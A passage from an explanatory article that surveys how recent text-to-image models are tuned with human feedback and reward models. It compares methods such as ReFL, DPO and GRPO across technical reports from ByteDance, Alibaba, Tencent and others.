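HERO needed a quarter as much feedback as D3PO to correct deformed body parts. It needed about 500 pieces of feedback for other tasks, including counting, matching personal taste and reducing sexual content. For example, when prompted for a "photo of one blue rose in a vase", the tuned model got the number, colour and vase right more reliably than the baselines.

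The saving comes partly from a narrower goal. The reward measures similarity to one picture that one person chose, and new images start near earlier successful ones. Hiranaka and colleagues acknowledge that starting more images near the best one speeds up training but may reduce variety. This approach suits someone who wants a particular kind of image better than it suits a developer with millions of users.

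They say direct methods can't use human feedback because it isn't differentiable. But the similarity score in step 3 is a differentiable function of the latent, much like Ding and colleagues' latent scorer. A direct method could follow the score's gradient, though a network trained on so few labels would probably be easy to exploit.

### Developers use the approaches in sequence

Technical reports on image models usually describe several training stages that use different approaches for different purposes. The first is typically ordinary training on carefully chosen images, as with Emu. *Seedream 2.0* (2025), on ByteDance's Chinese-English generator, describes two such stages. ByteDance first trained on millions of hand-picked images combined with the best of the pre-training data, then fine-tuned on a small artistic set. The team also added generated images labelled as negative samples,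 much like the "Weird image." captions. The artistic images made the model's pictures more beautiful but less faithful to the prompt, so the team changed how often each kind of image appeared in training.

The Seedream team then tuned the model directly, backpropagating the scores of several reward models as ReFL does. They had also tried DPO and DDPO, but chose this method because they found it efficient with several rewards at once, though they give no figures for the comparison. Their three scorers, for prompt match, aesthetics and text rendering, were all CLIP models, so their gradients were easy to obtain. After each round, people judged the new model's images, and the team retrained the scorer to detect typical failures in them before tuning again.

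*DreamLite* (2026) also describes supervised fine-tuning followed by ReFL, on a model small enough to run on a phone. Its reward model is HPSv3, which has seven billion parameters, so a large reward model doesn't rule out direct tuning. The team capped the reward at 11 to limit reward hacking.

The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) says that Alibaba's Qwen team instead did most of its preference training with DPO, partly because it takes less computation, and then used GRPO for a smaller final refinement. The *Ovis-Image Technical Report* describes the same order.

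Tencent's *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) combines the most approaches and states the purpose of each. DPO reduces artefacts and distorted shapes. MixGRPO, a policy gradient, then improves prompt match, realism and visual appeal. SRPO, which uses the reward's gradient, comes last and adds realism and clarity. The team pairs SRPO with an in-house method that moves the model towards a distribution of high-reward images.

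In May 2026, the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* described a shorter sequence, in which GRPO directly follows supervised fine-tuning. The supervised stage took about 10,000 updates, compared with 950,000 for pre-training.

| Report | Date | Stages after pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| *Seedream 2.0* | March 2025 | Continued training on selected images, supervised fine-tuning, reward backpropagation |
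| *Qwen-Image Technical Report* | August 2025 | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, GRPO |
| *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* | September 2025 | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, MixGRPO, SRPO and the in-house method |
| *Ovis-Image Technical Report* | November 2025 | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, GRPO |
| *DreamLite* | March 2026 | Supervised fine-tuning, ReFL |
| *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* | May 2026 | Supervised fine-tuning, GRPO, distillation into fewer sampling steps |

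Other recent models use different methods in the last training stage. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), which works on pixels instead of latents, applies GRPO after supervised fine-tuning and includes text-recognition accuracy in the reward. *SeFi-Image* (2026) uses DiffusionNFT. It discards prompts whose images all score about the same, then trains on the best and worst images for each remaining prompt.

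*Kandinsky 5.0* (2025) describes a reward model that needed no preference labels. Its developers assumed that real images from the fine-tuning set are better than images from the fine-tuned generator, which are in turn better than images from the pre-trained generator. Human taste influences the reward model only through the choice of fine-tuning images, so the reward stage pushes the generator further towards the same images as the supervised stage.

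The Qwen team also sorts Qwen-Image-2.0's failures by cause. For failures caused by missing knowledge of a subject, they look for more training images. For failures caused by misinterpreted prompts, they improve the model that rewrites prompts. They adjust the rewards only when they attribute a failure to too little reinforcement learning. This division fits the evidence that preference training mostly brings out abilities the base model already has.

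### What Qwen's ablations show

*Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the reinforcement-learning stage in unusual detail. The reward models are vision-language models on remote servers. They score images in the background while the generator makes more, so training rarely waits for a score. A policy gradient suits this setup, whereas direct tuning would need the server to return a gradient for every image.

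Several of their findings concern choices that small experiments often leave open:

- Training on all 40 denoising steps led to reward hacking within a few iterations. They now train on a subset, mostly the noisy early steps.
- Using classifier-free guidance both to generate images and in the training loss made the images collapse. Leaving it out of both raised the reward, but the model gradually forgot artistic styles and the faces of celebrities. Using guidance only to generate the images avoided both problems.
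- A scorer trained on marks from 1 to 5 led to better-looking images than one trained on pairs. The annotators followed different instructions for the two datasets, so the format may not be the only cause.

The evidence for the last two findings is sample images, without a vote or a score.

Xu, Gao and colleagues train separate models for generating and for editing images, because improving one task can harm the other. They then combine the two by distillation. A student model, which starts from the base model, generates an image, and at every latent along the way it learns to match the velocity of the teacher for that task:

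$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n}\big\lVert v_\theta(z_{t_n},t_n,c) - v_{\text{teacher}}(z_{t_n},t_n,c)\big\rVert^2\right].$$

This stage needs no reward model. The loss is a squared error in the velocity, as in ordinary training, but the latents come from the student and the targets from a model already trained with rewards. In the developers' sample images, the student did better than a single model trained on both tasks at once.

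In a public arena where users vote between two anonymous images, the final model's Elo rating rose from 1,115 to 1,193 for generation and from 1,256 to 1,349 for editing. By the usual Elo formula, people would prefer the tuned model's images about 61% of the time for generation and 63% for editing. These votes measure the whole process, so they don't show how much GRPO contributed compared with the rewards or the distillation. The Qwen team has since released a successor, Qwen Image 3.0, and *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites it.

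### What developers keep to themselves

Reports on closed models are less informative. The *Seedream 3.0* report lists continued training, supervised fine-tuning, human-feedback alignment and prompt rewriting. It describes the new reward model but doesn't name the algorithm that trains the generator on its scores, so it is unclear whether ByteDance still used backpropagation once the reward model grew past 20 billion parameters. For Seedream 5.0 Pro, ByteDance Seed's *Beyond Generation, It Understands Design* presents product features such as infographics and text in more than ten languages.

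Open weights let other researchers tune a model their own way, even when its developer has not explained how it was tuned. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* describes further training of two such models, FLUX.2 [dev] and Ideogram 4. The method uses one stage for preference rewards and another for rewards based on written criteria, then averages the weights of the best model from each. Like the Qwen team's distillation, this combines the results of training on separate rewards, so no single run has to satisfy all of them.
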